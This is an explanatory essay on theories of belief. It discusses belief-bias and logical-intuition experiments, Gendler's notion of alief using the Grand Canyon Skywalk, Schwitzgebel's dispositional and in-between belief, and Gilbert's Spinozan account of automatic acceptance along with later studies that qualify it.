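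Halfway through, the students had a lesson in logic, with diagrams showing why the matching but invalid arguments fail. If they had been using logic to judge believability, the lesson should have reduced the 46-point gap. The gap fell to 37 points, too small a drop to distinguish from no change, while the corresponding gap for judgements of logic fell from 81 points to 50. However, the students had not learned much, scoring 67 percent on a test where guessing would have earned 50.

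The second experiment therefore used only the four patterns in the table, and its lesson covered all of them. Students who scored below 90 percent started the lesson again, up to a limit of three attempts. Of the 130 students, 98 reached the target. When they judged logic, the gap between matching and non-matching invalid arguments dropped from 93 points to 21, so the lesson had worked. When they judged believability, the gap rose by 12 points, but this change was not reliable.

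One finding from this second experiment does support logical intuition. In judgements of believability, the gap was 72 points for arguments where validity and matching varied together and 55 points where only matching varied. Something other than matching seems to have contributed to the larger gap, and Ghasemi and colleagues accept that it may have been logic.

The comparison before training is better evidence than the training result because it does not depend on whether a short lesson can change intuitions. According to De Neys, intuitions of this kind come from long practice, so a lesson lasting part of an hour could improve what people can work out without changing their first reactions. Ghasemi and colleagues answer that people have had years of practice with "if" and that short lessons have improved fast answers to problems like the bat and ball. They also raise an objection that does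 apply to the comparison before training. If hungry people have usually eaten too little, then learning that John has eaten too little makes it more likely that he is hungry. Students who accepted the backwards argument may have been responding to this evidence, which takes more than noticing repeated words but does not require a grasp of validity.

### Conflict in the wrong place

If people take some invalid arguments to be valid, researchers may have looked for conflict between logic and belief in the wrong problems. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) gives the example "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." Researchers count this as a case of conflict because the argument is invalid but its conclusion is believable. But a person who feels that the conclusion follows has no conflict to detect. She would have one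 if the argument were about humans instead of roses, because it would then seem to show that humans are flowers. Researchers count that version as free of conflict because the argument is invalid and its conclusion is unbelievable.

Kosourikhina and Handley analysed 94 students' answers to 64 arguments, half of them valid. The students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each argument.

| Average confidence | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief disagree |
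|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 76 | 69 |
| Invalid arguments | 66 | 72 |

When logic and belief disagreed, the students' confidence fell for valid arguments, as conflict detection predicts, but rose for invalid ones. Both results make sense if the students tended to feel that all the conclusions followed and lost confidence whenever a conclusion was hard to believe.

The students also had seven seconds to judge each of a set of arguments containing made-up words, such as "If a reptile is a yesp, then it is a saig", so they could not rely on their opinions. They accepted 73 percent of the valid arguments and 66 percent of the invalid ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 151 people, the figures were 63 and 62 percent. If people had reliable intuitions about which of these arguments were valid, we would expect them to have accepted the valid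 ones more often.

Brisson and colleagues had also found reversed effects on invalid arguments, but when they compared arguments with equally believable conclusions, conflict between logic and belief still had a separate effect. Kosourikhina and Handley did not find this separate effect in their data.

People did lose confidence when their reactions clashed, so these results do not count against conflict detection itself. De Neys's revised model requires only that two intuitions compete, and neither has to be logical. But we can no longer infer from someone's hesitation that she sensed the logic of the argument.

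Problems about probability have produced results more favourable to logical intuition. In *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) told 45 students about groups such as 995 IT engineers and 5 boxers, from which someone strong had been picked. The students were asked to estimate the chance that this person belonged to one of the groups, using either the stereotype alone or the numbers alone. The researchers scored how well each estimate fitted the instruction. Scores averaged 83 out of 100 when the stereotype and the numbers agreed and 61 when they disagreed, and the drop was similar under both instructions. In a second experiment with less lopsided groups, such as 700 and 300, scores fell less, from 67 to 57.

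The numbers evidently influenced students who were trying to ignore them. But Ghasemi and colleagues point out that people can get these problems right just by favouring the larger group, without understanding how to combine the numbers with the description. The students in the first experiment also took six to eight seconds on average to respond, which is long enough for some deliberation.

### One scale of strength

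Other critics question whether belief bias calls for two kinds of thinking at all. They borrow signal detection theory, a statistical model that psychologists also use for memory and perception. In this model, each argument strikes a person as more or less strong, and she accepts it if its strength passes her threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two ranges overlap, so she makes mistakes. In the simplest version, her ability to tell valid from invalid arguments is:

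d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of valid arguments a person accepts, and F is the share of invalid arguments they accept. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

A believable conclusion might only lower a person's threshold for accepting an argument. Suppose her d′, a measure of how well she tells valid arguments from invalid ones, is always 1. With a low threshold for believable conclusions, she might accept 97 percent of valid arguments and 80 percent of invalid ones, a gap of 17 points. With a high threshold for unbelievable conclusions, she would accept 39 and 10 percent, a gap of 29. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives an interaction of −12, although her d′ is the same in both cases. The gap is smaller for believable conclusions because her acceptance rate for valid arguments is already close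 to 100 percent.

Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias works by changing people's threshold for accepting an argument. They asked people to rate their confidence in each answer, which shows how many arguments they would have accepted with a stricter or looser threshold. Plotting acceptance of valid arguments against acceptance of invalid ones at each threshold produces a curve. If believability affects only the threshold, believable and unbelievable arguments should fall on the same curve, and in their data they did. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability did not generally change how well people told valid from invalid arguments, although it did for some people, depending on their reasoning ability.

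The 1983 figures fit less well. For the experiment with 64 students, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. But pooling the answers of people who differ can distort such estimates, and Trippas and colleagues used a method that allows for those differences.

Even a perfect fit would not show that only one process was at work, because the model takes the strength of each argument as given, and Type 1 and Type 2 processing could both contribute to that strength. Ghasemi and colleagues looked for evidence of more than one underlying quantity by comparing judgements of logic with judgements of believability. If a single quantity determined both, a change that raised one should never lower the other. Their data contradicted this prediction in both experiments. But the students were answering two different questions and might have applied different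 thresholds to the same information. Ghasemi and colleagues mention a one-process model of this sort that nobody has yet tested on such judgements.

A fairer test would ask people the same question with and without a deadline. If people judge arguments on a single scale of strength and haste only makes those judgments less precise, the arguments should keep the same order of acceptance. That account could not explain a reversal in which people in a hurry accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion more often than a valid one with an unbelievable conclusion, but did the opposite when they had time to think.

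### Agreeing with a rule and following it

Ruth reads "If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little" and "John is hungry." She says it follows that he has eaten too little. Her answer agrees with modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer the second half of an "if" sentence from that sentence and its first half. It does not show she followed the rule, because she would have given the same answer by noticing that the parts match.

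To find out, we could ask her about the backwards argument: John has eaten too little, so he is hungry. If she accepts it just as readily, we have no reason to credit her with using modus ponens in particular. She may be matching, or she may have read "if" as "if and only if", which would make the backwards argument valid. Ghasemi and colleagues think this reading is uncommon, since people accept the backwards argument less often. If she rejects it and points out that John might be ill, we have much better grounds for saying that she reasoned from what the premises allow.

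We can also easily attribute the wrong belief to someone who accepts the cigarette argument. She has said the conclusion follows, but she may only be agreeing that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which she already believed. We could ask her to imagine that all addictive things are expensive cigarettes. If she says at once that the argument fails, she had few of the dispositions of someone who believes the conclusion follows.

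Now suppose Ruth has taken the lesson in logic. Like many students in the second experiment, she rejects the backwards argument when asked about its logic but still finds its conclusion more believable because the parts match. A representationalist can say that she has stored the rule and retrieves it only when the question is about logic. A dispositionalist would say that she reasons by the rule when asked about validity, but that it would be misleading to say more generally that she thinks about arguments this way.

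## Fear on a safe glass walkway and belief as dispositions

Ruth judged the same argument differently depending on what she was asked. In other cases, what a person says seems to conflict with how her body reacts. The Grand Canyon Skywalk, which opened in 2007, is a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. That spring, a newspaper reporter saw a woman there gripping the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move towards the transparent middle.

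Suppose Hana visits the Skywalk. She knows that steel supports the walkway, and she has watched dozens of people cross it. She sincerely says that it is safe, but she trembles when she steps onto the glass. Does she believe that it is safe?

### Belief and alief

Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, would say that Hana believes the glass will hold, since she would bet on it and reasons from that assumption. But Hana is also in another state, which Gendler calls an alief. An alief is a cluster of responses that tend to be activated together, typically with three parts. Hana's consists of the appearance of a cliff edge (representational), fear (affective) and a readiness to step back (behavioural). The alief includes the readiness to step back but not the step itself, so Hana can have it and still walk forward.

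On a wooden porch, what Hana sees and what she intends prompt the same movements. On the glass, it looks to her as if she is walking off a cliff, while the signals from her inner ear and feet are consistent with solid ground. The mismatch makes her dizzy, and her urge to retreat conflicts with her intention to go on.

Gendler considers several more familiar explanations. Hana is not deceiving herself, since she readily says what she believes. She has not forgotten that the walkway is safe, because she can tremble while thinking about its safety. Doubt is harder to rule out, because people who doubt also hesitate. But if Hana had doubted the glass, she would afterwards feel lucky that it had held, and she does not.

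The philosopher H. H. Price described people who avoid walking under ladders but forget their qualms when they are about to miss a train. He called this half-belief, a state that people throw off when circumstances change. Gendler asks what she would do if her child were in danger on the far side of a chasm and the only way across was a glass bridge. She plausibly predicts that she would cross but still shudder, even though she would be as certain that the bridge was safe as if the drop were five feet.

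Hana might also be imagining a fall. Gendler uses a 1990 experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues to show that imagination cannot explain all such reactions. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened with sugar from the second bottle. Anyone who imagined what that label described would have imagined a bottle without poison, so the word "cyanide" itself seems to have triggered the reaction.

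### Alief and Type 1 processing

Gendler describes aliefs as associative, automatic and "arational", and says that we share them with other animals. Theorists used to describe System 1 in much the same way. Gendler also suggests that many of the errors Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in people's judgements were decisions based on alief.

But alief is a state, whereas Type 1 processing is a way of arriving at a state. Type 1 processing can produce an alief, but it can also produce the answer "10 cents" without any fear or urge to move. Omar also accepts 10 cents as the answer, while Hana rejects the idea that she is about to fall. Belief does not correspond to Type 2 processing either, because Hana may have come to believe that the walkway was safe by seeing other people on it, without deliberating.

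Deliberation also affects the two cases differently. If Omar adds up the prices, he will probably change his answer, but Hana may still tremble even after going over the engineering many times. For Gendler, this is the main difference between alief and belief. A belief should change when a person learns that it is false, but an alief depends on associations built up by experience, and only new experience can change it. Someone who worked on the Skywalk every day might eventually stop trembling.

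Gendler thinks alief also guides much of what people do when it doesn't seem to conflict with their beliefs. For this claim she relies on priming experiments, including one in which people walked more slowly to a lift after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. In 2008 she considered the basic phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt. Researchers have since failed to replicate some of the best-known results, including that one, though the Skywalk case does not depend on these experiments.

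### Belief as a match to a stereotype

In Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, fear can be part of the evidence about what someone believes. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) starts from the idea of a stereotype, a cluster of properties that people associate with something. Tigers, for example, are stereotypically striped and four-legged, though a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. In a dispositional stereotype, the properties are dispositions, or tendencies to do or undergo something under certain conditions. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person, for instance, includes getting angry at small provocations and taking a long time to cool off.

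Beliefs have dispositional stereotypes too. To believe something, according to Schwitzgebel, is to match the stereotype for that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". The dispositions fall into three main groups:

- **Behavioural dispositions** concern speech and action. Someone who believes the walkway is safe will tend to say so and be willing to walk on it.
- **Phenomenal dispositions** concern conscious experience. She will tend to feel calm about the walkway, and would be surprised if it cracked.
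- **Cognitive dispositions** concern inferences and other changes of mind. She will tend to conclude that the man walking ahead of her is safe too.

The phenomenal dispositions help answer a familiar objection to behaviourism. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. A theory that defines belief by behaviour alone has trouble counting them as believers, but Schwitzgebel can count them because they still have the right feelings and make the right inferences.

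No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even a feeling of agreement is not enough, since people sometimes agree with sentences they do not understand. Some dispositions are more central than others, and their importance also depends on why we want to know what someone believes. Schwitzgebel's example is a child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but is unsure who the Pilgrims were. We can say she believes it if we want to know how she will do in a quiz about dates, but we might hesitate if we want to know whether she understands American history.

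People can also have a disposition without showing it. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and does not offer any to a thirsty guest. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions, and if they fully excuse a deviation from the behavior expected of a believer, it does not count against the belief. He doubts that any rule can identify these conditions, but he suggests considering how far the deviation is likely to spread and how much it matters. Joe's deviation does not spread far, because he would still go to the fridge when he wanted a beer and be surprised to find none.

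Other deviations have no such excuse. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies it, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing and not believing that her son smokes. This is different from being 60 percent sure, because she is confident of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at night. It is also different from our not knowing what she thinks, because we could know everything about her and still have no simple answer to whether she believes it.

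### Two frightened visitors

Gilbert Ryle, whose work inspired Schwitzgebel's account, wrote that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will tend to shudder and skate warily. By the same reasoning, Hana's trembling is part of the stereotype for believing that the walkway is dangerous, so a dispositionalist cannot ignore it.

The table compares her with Tom, another imaginary visitor who trembles and sincerely says that the walkway is safe.

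| Disposition of someone who believes it is safe | Kind | Hana | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says sincerely that it is safe | Behavioural | Yes | Yes |
| Is willing to step onto the glass | Behavioural | Yes | Yes |
| Walks at a normal pace | Behavioural | No | No |
| Would let a child go ahead | Behavioural | Yes | No |
| Feels calm on the glass | Phenomenal | No | No |
| Would be surprised if it cracked | Phenomenal | Yes | No |
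| Concludes that heavier visitors are safe too | Cognitive | Yes | No |

Hana lacks only the dispositions that depend on how she feels and moves when she can see the drop. If she shut her eyes, much of her fear might go away. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel says that a man trembling on a high glass floor does believe the floor is solid, because he deviates only narrowly from the stereotype of someone with that belief, and arguably has an excuse. For the same reasons, Hana believes the walkway is safe.

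Tom says the same words and trembles just as much, but his fear also affects his inferences and his decisions about other people. He would worry about a heavy man far ahead of him, and he would keep his children off the glass even when he was safely on the rim. What he sees when he looks down cannot explain this. On Schwitzgebel's account, Tom is in between believing and not believing that the walkway is safe.

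Gendler and Schwitzgebel therefore agree about Hana, and Gendler herself denies that her examples are in-between beliefs. They are more likely to disagree about someone like Kaipeng, whom Schwitzgebel describes as a trembling Stoic. Kaipeng sincerely judges that death is not bad and has arguments for this that he finds convincing. But he trembles on the battlefield, regrets the deaths of good people for their own sake, and takes care to avoid dying. Gendler's approach suggests that he believes death is not bad but has a contrary alief. Schwitzgebel thinks that Kaipeng's fear of death affects too much of his life for that, and places him in between believing and not believing that death is not bad.

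### What the two-system division adds

The two-system division could help a dispositionalist explain why some of Hana's dispositions fit the belief that the walkway is safe and others do not. Seeing the drop triggers her fear automatically, whatever she thinks about the steel. Her answers and plans draw on what she knows, and the harder ones also need working memory. The stereotype for the belief leaves out the mechanism behind these dispositions, and the two-system division supplies part of it.

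It may also lead to predictions. If Hana needs working memory to keep walking despite the urge to retreat, then giving her a long number to remember might make her stop. The task might also distract her from the drop and make walking easier, so an experimenter would have to measure her fear separately. The experiment could show how she keeps going, but not which of her dispositions make up her belief.

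Lack of control should not excuse every Type 1 reaction. If it did, it would also excuse Kaipeng's fear and remove most of what makes his case puzzling. We would in effect be saying that people believe whatever they conclude on reflection. Schwitzgebel suggests rejecting an excuse if accepting it would make the stereotype less useful. Excusing all automatic reactions would do this, because we could then infer much less from the stereotype about how believers behave.

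Hana's trembling is weak evidence of what she believes about the glass, even if she cannot fake it or hold it back. Many people would tremble at the sight of such a drop whether or not they trusted the glass. Letting a child go ahead is much better evidence, because people who doubted the glass would be far less likely to do it.

### Considered judgement against automatic reactions

Intellectualism about belief is the view that anyone who sincerely agrees with a claim believes it, or very nearly does. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* contrasts this with pragmatism, the view that full belief also requires acting accordingly. Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman are close to intellectualism, since they tie belief to people's rational, thoughtful responses and explain habits and automatic reactions in some other way.

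One argument for this view is that beliefs should respond to evidence, and considered judgements seem to respond to it better than fears do. Zimmerman adds that our ways of criticising beliefs do not suit cases where someone merely reacts automatically. It would be pointless to call Hana ignorant or hand her another engineering report, because she already accepts that the walkway is safe.

Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence more than this argument implies. When he starts using a new car park, he soon begins to leave his office in a different direction, sometimes without any further thought. But considered judgements can be stubborn, especially when they are part of someone's politics or self-image. This is a good reply to the claim that automatic reactions in general ignore evidence, but it does not help much with Hana, whose fear persists despite all the evidence she has.

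David Hunter takes nearly the opposite view to intellectualism, and holds that people can believe things they judge to be false. He defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. Even this definition suggests that Hana believes the walkway is safe, because stepping onto glass that was about to break would be a poor way to achieve her goals. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, which also discusses the Skywalk, recommends replacing intellectualism with an account based on action. Anyone who adopts such an account has to decide how much weight to give an involuntary tremble compared with a deliberate step over a 4,000-foot drop.

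Schwitzgebel counts both judgements and automatic reactions towards what a person believes, but reactions need not all have equal weight. Automatic reactions can also support what a person says. If the glass cracked, Hana's immediate surprise would be good evidence that she had expected it to hold. Someone who thought belief depended only on considered judgement would have to treat that surprise as irrelevant to what she had believed. It seems better to ask how closely each reaction depends on what the person takes to be true.

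### Whether alief is a single kind of state

Gendler discusses a worry, which she credits to Andy Egan, that an alief is just a representation, a feeling and an urge to move occurring together, all of which philosophers already had words for. She replies that needing three words to describe a state does not show that it is made up of three others. A baby may have a single response to its mother that includes warmth and getting ready to drink, and only later develop separate beliefs and desires. This example shows only that alief could be basic. Gendler also allows that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling or a readiness to move, which makes it harder to argue that the three parts form a unit.

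In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum presses the objection with a dilemma about alief's representational part. If this part is propositional, meaning that it represents something as being the case, then alief looks much like belief, since believing that there is a tiger in your bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run. But if it is only a string of associated ideas, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", it cannot explain why Rozin's participants avoided one particular cup rather than the window or the experimenter. Mandelbaum argues that they must have had a thought about the contents of that bottle.

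He also thinks these states take part in inferences. In one set of experiments, people would pay more for clothing worn by a celebrity they admired, but the extra value fell sharply if someone had washed it. An association between the celebrity and the clothing does not explain why washing matters. It makes more sense if people assume, without admitting it, that something of the celebrity is in the fabric and can be washed out. Mandelbaum suspects that this assumption is an ordinary unconscious belief that contradicts what people say they believe.

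This argument is strong in the clothing case but weaker in the Skywalk case. If Hana unconsciously believed that she was about to fall, we would expect her to draw conclusions from that belief, such as that the people beside her were in danger, but she does not seem to. Her fear has a particular object, since she shrinks from the glass ahead and not from the guard's arm, but a visual experience of a drop ahead could explain this without any belief.

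Mandelbaum's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that fear explains why the visitor feels afraid and an impulse to move explains why she backs away, so calling the combination an "alief" adds nothing. To show that the term adds something, Gendler would need an effect that the parts could not explain separately. Mandelbaum suggests looking for states that have propositional content but do not change as evidence against them accumulates. Albahari (2014) accepts alief as a real category, but one that explains less than Gendler thought. If Mandelbaum is right, we can still say that Hana believes the walkway is safe and is afraid, but we do not need to say that her fear belongs to a newly discovered kind of mental state.

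### Whether "in-between" avoids the question

A critic may feel that saying Tom is "in between" believing and not believing the walkway is safe avoids the question. Schwitzgebel replies that some questions do not have a yes-or-no answer. He gives the example of his computer, which is stable except after he has printed something. If his son wants to play games on it, he can call it stable, but if a friend wants to print her dissertation, he should not. Once he has said when it crashes, there is no further fact about whether it is really stable.

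Similarly, we can say that Tom believes the walkway is safe if we want to predict what he will say in a survey of visitors, but we should say that he does not quite believe it if we want to predict whether he will bring his children. Calling him "in between" would be evasive if we stopped there, since the label applies equally to Geraldine and Kaipeng, whose dispositions are quite different. To make the label informative, we have to say which dispositions Tom has and which he lacks.

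A critic might say that Tom believes the walkway is safe when he answers the survey but stops believing it when he looks down. Darrell Rowbottom has suggested explaining some conflicts this way. Schwitzgebel objects that this view leaves us with nothing to say about what a person believes when she is thinking about something else. It also does not easily explain conflicting reactions that occur at the same moment, as when Tom reassures another visitor while gripping the rail.

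But this defence of in-between belief does not show that beliefs are dispositions. Schwitzgebel himself argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that representationalists can also allow in-between cases. A person may use a stored representation in some of the ways that belief requires but not in others. A representationalist could say that Tom has stored "the walkway is safe" and uses it when he answers questions, but not when he decides what his children may do.

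Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for denying that sincere judgement is enough for belief. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that where the world has no sharp boundaries, we can choose between accounts partly by how useful they are. If sincere judgement were enough, people could too easily assume they were free of prejudice because they sincerely rejected it. That is a good reason to count everyday reactions when we ask about someone's values, but a much weaker one when we ask whether Hana believes a glass floor is safe, because she would not be flattering herself by saying she did.

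## The distracted reader and belief as stored representation

A representationalist who says that Tom has stored "the walkway is safe" needs to explain how people come to store such claims. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Baruch Spinoza held that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a further step.

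Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two views to two ways of running a library. In Descartes's library, the librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has checked. In Spinoza's library, only fiction gets a tag, which saves work but means that a new novel looks like non-fiction until the librarian tags it. If she always finishes the job, both libraries end up equally well sorted, so an observer can tell which system she uses only by interrupting her.

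### Interrupting a reader

In the first experiment, 35 students thought they were learning Hopi. A computer showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. The supposed Hopi words were nonsense, so the students could not judge the sentences from what they already knew. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing true, false, no information or never seen.

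In the second experiment, twenty students watched videos of smiling men and learned that some were really happy and others were only pretending. This time the students had to say whether the interrupting tone was high or low. The table shows how often people in the two experiments remembered the label correctly.

| | True, no interruption | True, interrupted | False, no interruption | False, interrupted |
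|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopi sentences | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Interruption did not worsen people's memory for which sentences were true, but it made them much worse at remembering which were false. They called 33 percent of the false Hopi sentences true when interrupted, compared with 21 percent when not interrupted, a difference just short of statistical significance. Interruption did not make them call true sentences false more often.

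Students who had missed the label probably did not simply guess "true". When the test included sentences they had never seen, they wrongly called 8 percent of them false and only 3 percent true. They were also no slower to answer about interrupted sentences, though they might have been if they were unsure. A better reason for caution is that each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, and the group called these sentences false about as often as true (35 and 33 percent).

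Acceptance might also be a sensible policy, since most of what people hear is true, but then they should be able to drop it when they expect a lie. In the second experiment, the students sometimes learned that a smile was false before they saw it, and this did not seem to protect them. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people cannot easily choose to start from doubt. However, the analysis covered only 18 students, who each saw one interrupted false smile labelled beforehand and one labelled afterwards, so it could easily have missed a difference.

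A third experiment involved no interruption. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, and then either judged whether further sentences about glarks were true or read them as quickly as possible. Students who had speed-read a false sentence about ten seconds earlier judged it correctly 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 83.1 percent without the earlier reading. For true sentences, speed-reading raised accuracy from 91.6 to 95.9 percent.

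The sentences may have seemed true because they were familiar. Gilbert and colleagues object that students who had already judged a false sentence did better the second time. But those students could remember having just answered "no", which would have helped them resist the feeling of familiarity.

Misremembering a sentence's label is also different from believing the sentence. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, therefore studied decisions. In two of their experiments, participants read statements about a criminal defendant, some of them labelled false, and recommended a prison sentence. Numbers scrolled past as they read, and some participants had to watch for the digit 5.

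According to the website Read the Sequences, distracted participants recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem less serious, and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. Participants who could ignore the numbers recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively. In a third experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read about.

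### Acceptance for System 1, doubt for System 2

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman explained these findings in terms of two systems. System 1 tries to believe whatever a person hears, and System 2 is responsible for doubting it. His example is the sentence "whitefish eat candy". Readers probably get a faint impression of fish and sweets, because System 1 automatically looks for some connection that would make the sentence true. System 2 can then reject the sentence, but when it is busy or lazy, Kahneman says, people will believe almost anything.

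On this account, accepting a claim is Type 1 processing and rejecting it is Type 2. This applies exclusivity to doubt, since it assumes that only deliberation can reject a claim. Fast correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem gave reason to question whether solving sums correctly requires deliberation, and later experiments on reading have raised a similar question about doubt.

### Informative and plausible statements

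Most of the evidence for the Spinozan account comes from invented facts, as Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann point out in *You don't have to believe*. Invented facts may be unusually hard to reject. If a twyrin is not a doctor, it could be anything else, so a student has to remember the original sentence and that it was false. But if you hear that a man does not own a television, you can form an impression of him straight away, perhaps as someone bookish.

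Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether the effect of interruption depends on how much a statement would tell people if it were false. They showed 20 students a series of faces, each with a statement about the person and a label marking it as true or false, and interrupted them with a tone on some trials. Some statements would tell people very little if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". Others would tell them much more, such as "this person owns a television". The researchers found the same pattern as Gilbert for the first kind, but for the second kind, interruption did not make students any worse at remembering that a statement was false.

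A defender of Spinoza could reply that the students accepted every statement at first, but rejected the informative ones so easily that they had finished before the tone. The second experiment is harder to explain this way. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", and then had to decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. The string might be "optimist", which people should recognise faster if they have just taken the statement to be true.

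| What the students knew about the statement | Average time to recognise a word like "optimist" |
|---|---|
| It was true | 626 ms |
| They had not yet learned whether it was true | 698 ms |
| It was false | 721 ms |

Statements without a label had an effect closer to that of statements labeled false than to that of statements labeled true. This counts against Spinoza's view that people accept whatever they understand, since on that view an unlabeled statement should have the same effect as one labeled true. However, the experiment was small and measured belief only indirectly. A student who sees the word "true" may simply think harder about what follows from the statement.

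*Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) revisited the Hopi experiment, varying the plausibility of the sentences. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which prevents choosing the analysis that gives the best result. The bias towards truth did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to take as false from the start. An earlier version of the work, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019), reported that people more often mistook falsehoods for truths when the statements were plausible, but truths for falsehoods when they were implausible.

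On Gilbert's account, plausibility should make no difference to the first step, because people accept a claim before they assess it. A defender could again suppose that people accept implausible claims for an instant and then reject them. Vorms and colleagues say they can rule out the explanations that would save the account. Even if they are wrong, this defence implies that distracted people can reject an implausible claim. In that case rejection does not always take much effort, and Kahneman was wrong to attribute all doubting to System 2.

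Distracted people seem to remember some false statements as true, but mainly when the statement is plausible and learning that it is false would tell them little. Some Type 1 processing apparently compares what people read with what they already know.

### Beliefs as sentences in the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) include automatic acceptance in a fuller theory of belief in *Against dispositionalism*. On their view, a belief is a stored mental representation with parts, rather like a sentence. The thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share a part that stands for tigers, which is why both are about the same animals. Because people can recombine these parts, anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can usually think that the mouse sees the tiger.

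A person can hope or doubt that it will rain as well as believe it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that these attitudes can all involve the same representation, and that a belief differs from the others in how the person acquires, uses and changes it. They expect psychology to supply the details. They draw on Gilbert's experiments to claim that people acquire beliefs automatically, without first deciding to. They add that people feel discomfort when they meet evidence against a belief, and that beliefs tend to grow stronger each time people think about them.

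Beliefs also have to work as premises. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". They then responded faster to an 8 after a 3 flashed too briefly for them to notice, but a hidden 8 did not speed up their response to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum infer that the mind applies modus ponens to the form of the stored sentence without deliberation. Ruth's answers about John's hunger, by contrast, might have come from matching. But people in the experiment had also just read the 3 before the 8, and a simple association in that order might produce the same result.

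A mind that accepts whatever it understands will soon contain contradictions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore combine their theory with fragmentation, the view that people store beliefs in separate groups that are active in different situations. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. If he had considered all three beliefs together, he would have noticed the contradiction. Other philosophers accept fragmentation without believing in stored representations, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that these philosophers only describe the inconsistency, whereas separate stores would explain it.

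The later experiments undermine only part of this theory. If people reject implausible claims at once, then understanding a claim doesn't always involve believing it. But people could still store the claims they do accept as sentence-like representations.

### What the interrupted reader believes

Suppose Ines is one of the students in the Hopi experiment. She reads that a twyrin is a doctor, sees the word "false", and hurries to press the button. At the end of the session she says that a twyrin is a doctor.

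On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, Ines believed the sentence when she understood it, and she still believes it because the tone stopped her from rejecting it. Their theory also implies that a reader whom nobody interrupts can keep believing a claim after rejecting it. On Gilbert's account, she would stop believing it, because rejecting a claim means changing its tag from true to false. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* reports Mandelbaum's view that someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" and rejects it as absurd still believes it, because the representation stays in her mind and affects her thinking, while she also believes that dogs are not made of paper.

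Mandelbaum (2014) acknowledges that this sounds odd. If someone warns you that every sentence on a list is false, you would expect to read the list without believing it. In support of the view, he and Quilty-Dunn point to the sleeper effect, in which people dismiss a claim because they distrust its source, but find it more convincing later, when they no longer connect it with that source. This suggests that they kept some record of the claim. But people also remember the plots of novels without believing them, so a record is not enough for belief. On representationalism's own terms, the person must also use the record as a believer would.

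Distracted people may meet that condition. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, a more recent defence of the Spinozan view, argues that people use information they accepted under load as a premise in further inferences. The prison sentences support this, because distracted participants apparently used false statements to work out how much punishment a criminal deserved. These results do not show that people who have successfully rejected a claim still believe it.

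A dispositionalist would want to know much more about Ines than that she is disposed to answer "true" in a vocabulary test. Would she look for a twyrin if someone fell ill on a visit to a Hopi village? Would she be surprised to hear that the word meant "tree"? If the answer to both is no, she has little of what makes up a belief, and we should say only that she remembers the sentence as one of the true ones.

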